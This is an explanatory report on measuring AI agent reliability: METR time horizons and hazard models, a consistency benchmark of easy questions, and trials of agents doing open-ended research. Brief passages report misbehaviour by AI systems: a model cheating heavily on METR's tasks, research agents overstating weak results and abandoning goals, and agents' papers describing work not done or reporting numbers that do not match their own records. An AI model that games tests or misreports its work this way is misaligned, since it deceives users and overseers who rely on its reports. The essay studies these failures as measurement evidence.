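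The 80% horizon is 0.32T, about a third of the 50% horizon, T. The 99% horizon is 0.0145T, about T/69. If an agent's T is 16 hours, its 80% horizon is about 5 hours and its 99% horizon is about 14 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, so the 99.9% horizon is under a minute and a half.

Under this model, with a doubling every 129 days, models would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about 26 months after reaching 50%. (Ord's own estimate was four years, because horizons were then doubling every seven months.)

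### Whether the model fits METR's results

The table compares the model's prediction with METR's 80% horizons. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the forum commenter tdko gives the 80% horizon for GPT-5. Metavert lists the six newer models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant | 80% horizon on METR's curve | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
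| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 h | 44 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 124 min | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 h | 336 min | 186 min | 5.6 |

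The ratio in the last column shows no sign of shrinking. It was lowest for the oldest model and has mostly been between 4 and 6 since, though the uncertainty is large: Opus 4.6's 50% horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. So failure rates have fallen at every task length, but the range of task lengths at which a model succeeds only sometimes has not narrowed in relative terms, and it has grown in hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell from 80% to 50% as task length rose from 15 minutes to an hour, while Mythos Preview's fell by the same amount between 3 hours and 17. Users who keep giving new models longer work will therefore keep encountering tasks that the models complete only sometimes.

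The constant-hazard model predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and the ratio is higher for all eight AI systems. The predicted 80% horizon lies within METR's interval for four of the six newest systems, and a quirk of the tasks they share could shift all the ratios in the same direction. Still, the model seems too optimistic about short tasks, and Ord has since abandoned it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's new conclusion that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

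Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish this either, because it compares different tasks and doesn't show how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but averaged over both kinds, the 50% horizon is 3.7 hours and the 80% horizon is 42 minutes, a ratio of 5.3. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

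METR's data contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user could learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, but still wouldn't know whether a given attempt at one of the mixed tasks would succeed.

Repeated attempts also provide evidence about the hazard. If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. Requiring four successes in a row should then cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.4. In Zhao's statistical model, this implies that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's new conclusion.

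That inference assumes that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with two open models on artificial tasks whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. How the hazard changes within a real task is therefore still unknown.

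This matters most for users who need very high reliability. Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is 15 minutes under the constant-hazard formula, but about 3.4 minutes if METR's curve is extended that far. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The newest models are also harder to measure. METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

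### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which leaves open whether models fail on tasks that take a person one minute. Humanity's First Exam tests this. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that seemed simple and that a model would look absurd for failing, and kept those that at least one of several models got wrong at least once in four attempts. A question entered the final set only if at least three of four people also answered its original version correctly. Each question has three close variants with changed names or layouts, so the set contains 136 families of four questions.

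The researchers ran each of the 18 models six times on every question. From these runs they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. By this strict standard, a model that misses one question in one of its six runs, and makes no other mistakes in the family, scores only 33% on that family.

The five best models, which get nearly every question right on one try, averaged 86% on this stricter measure. The strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, up from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. These are large improvements on the kind of failure that sceptics emphasise. The models also compare well with people, who got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try. However, nobody measured how consistent people would be across repeats and variants.

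A model that fails less often doesn't necessarily fail more consistently. One way to measure consistency is to take the questions that a model did not answer correctly in all four attempts, and calculate the share with mixed results instead of four wrong answers. The published averages imply a share of about 65% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, and about 62% for GPT-6.2 Sol, the second strongest. For GPT-6.2 Astra the share is about 16%, so its failures are nearly always on the same few questions. This could be the first sign that failures are becoming more consistent, but the evidence comes from one model and roughly a dozen questions.

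Even repeatable failures can be hard to foresee. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, so someone who had tried the other three would have had little warning. How hard people find a question is no guide either, since across 19 types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64). Other models' mistakes are a better guide. In one family about spatial reasoning, for example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

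The most common errors were in visual perception, and most of these were misjudged positions or miscounted objects. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose by only 3 points in vision, compared with 42 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation.

The researchers selected questions that some model had failed, which raises all these error rates. This affects comparisons between models less, because 16 of the 18 models were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

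### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The exam's questions and METR's tasks have answers that a grader can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that such tests give too favourable a picture. They accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended tasks, where someone has to judge what a good result would be. If they are right, reliability could rise quickly on the tasks people measure and slowly on much of the work people want done.

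Their main evidence is a pair of trials that all three took part in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one in each trial. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

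The agents did all the engineering without help, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems for reviews. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had nearly all the same faults.

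Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. There was also no human comparison. The original researchers had worked for months, and a paper that a person produced in six days might have been rejected too.

Other groups have found similar weaknesses. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies and listed the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that did not match its own records. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had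 not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement.

These studies are good evidence of a gap, but they don't show that it is growing, because each measured open-ended work at only one date. Accept-or-reject verdicts also hide progress, because a paper can improve a great deal and still be rejected. The closest evidence of a trend comes from software. In METR (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of those that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. In METR's study a year later, maintainers would have accepted roughly half of the newer models' passing changes. This weakly suggests that the gap is narrowing, though the two studies used different projects and reviewers.

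Verifiability may also not be what separates the tasks agents do reliably from those they don't. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI data in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. These failures were in coding, even though code is usually easier to test than a research idea.

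### What would settle the dispute

Every new model does better on old tasks, so researchers would have to test each model on tasks that are hard for it. They could choose tasks of the length that the model completes half the time, run each task repeatedly, and count how many it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For GPT-5, about a third of tasks had such mixed results. If capability makes failure less erratic, that share should fall from one generation to the next. With 200 tasks per model, the margin of error on a drop from a third to a sixth would be about 8 percentage points. METR's usual six runs per task would be too few, because an agent with a 95% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs 74% of the time and look consistent.

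Testers would also have to check whether the remaining failures are becoming easier to foresee. Before each new generation is tested, forecasters could register predictions of whether the model will succeed or fail on tasks where it succeeds about half the time. A steady rise in the predictions' AUROC, which measures how well they separate successes from failures, would mean users need less testing to find a model's limits. If AUROC stayed flat while time horizons kept doubling, users would need to find each new model's limits from scratch.

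For open-ended work, old and new models could attempt the same unpublished questions, alongside human researchers given the same six days. Reviewers would grade the papers on a fine scale without knowing which person or model wrote them. The models would also attempt verifiable tasks of similar length, so that testers could compare how fast scores rise on the two kinds of task. With twenty questions, three models would write 60 papers, costing up to $180,000 in model use at Kirgis and colleagues' budget. Reviewers may be harder to find than the money, since each paper would take an expert days to review.
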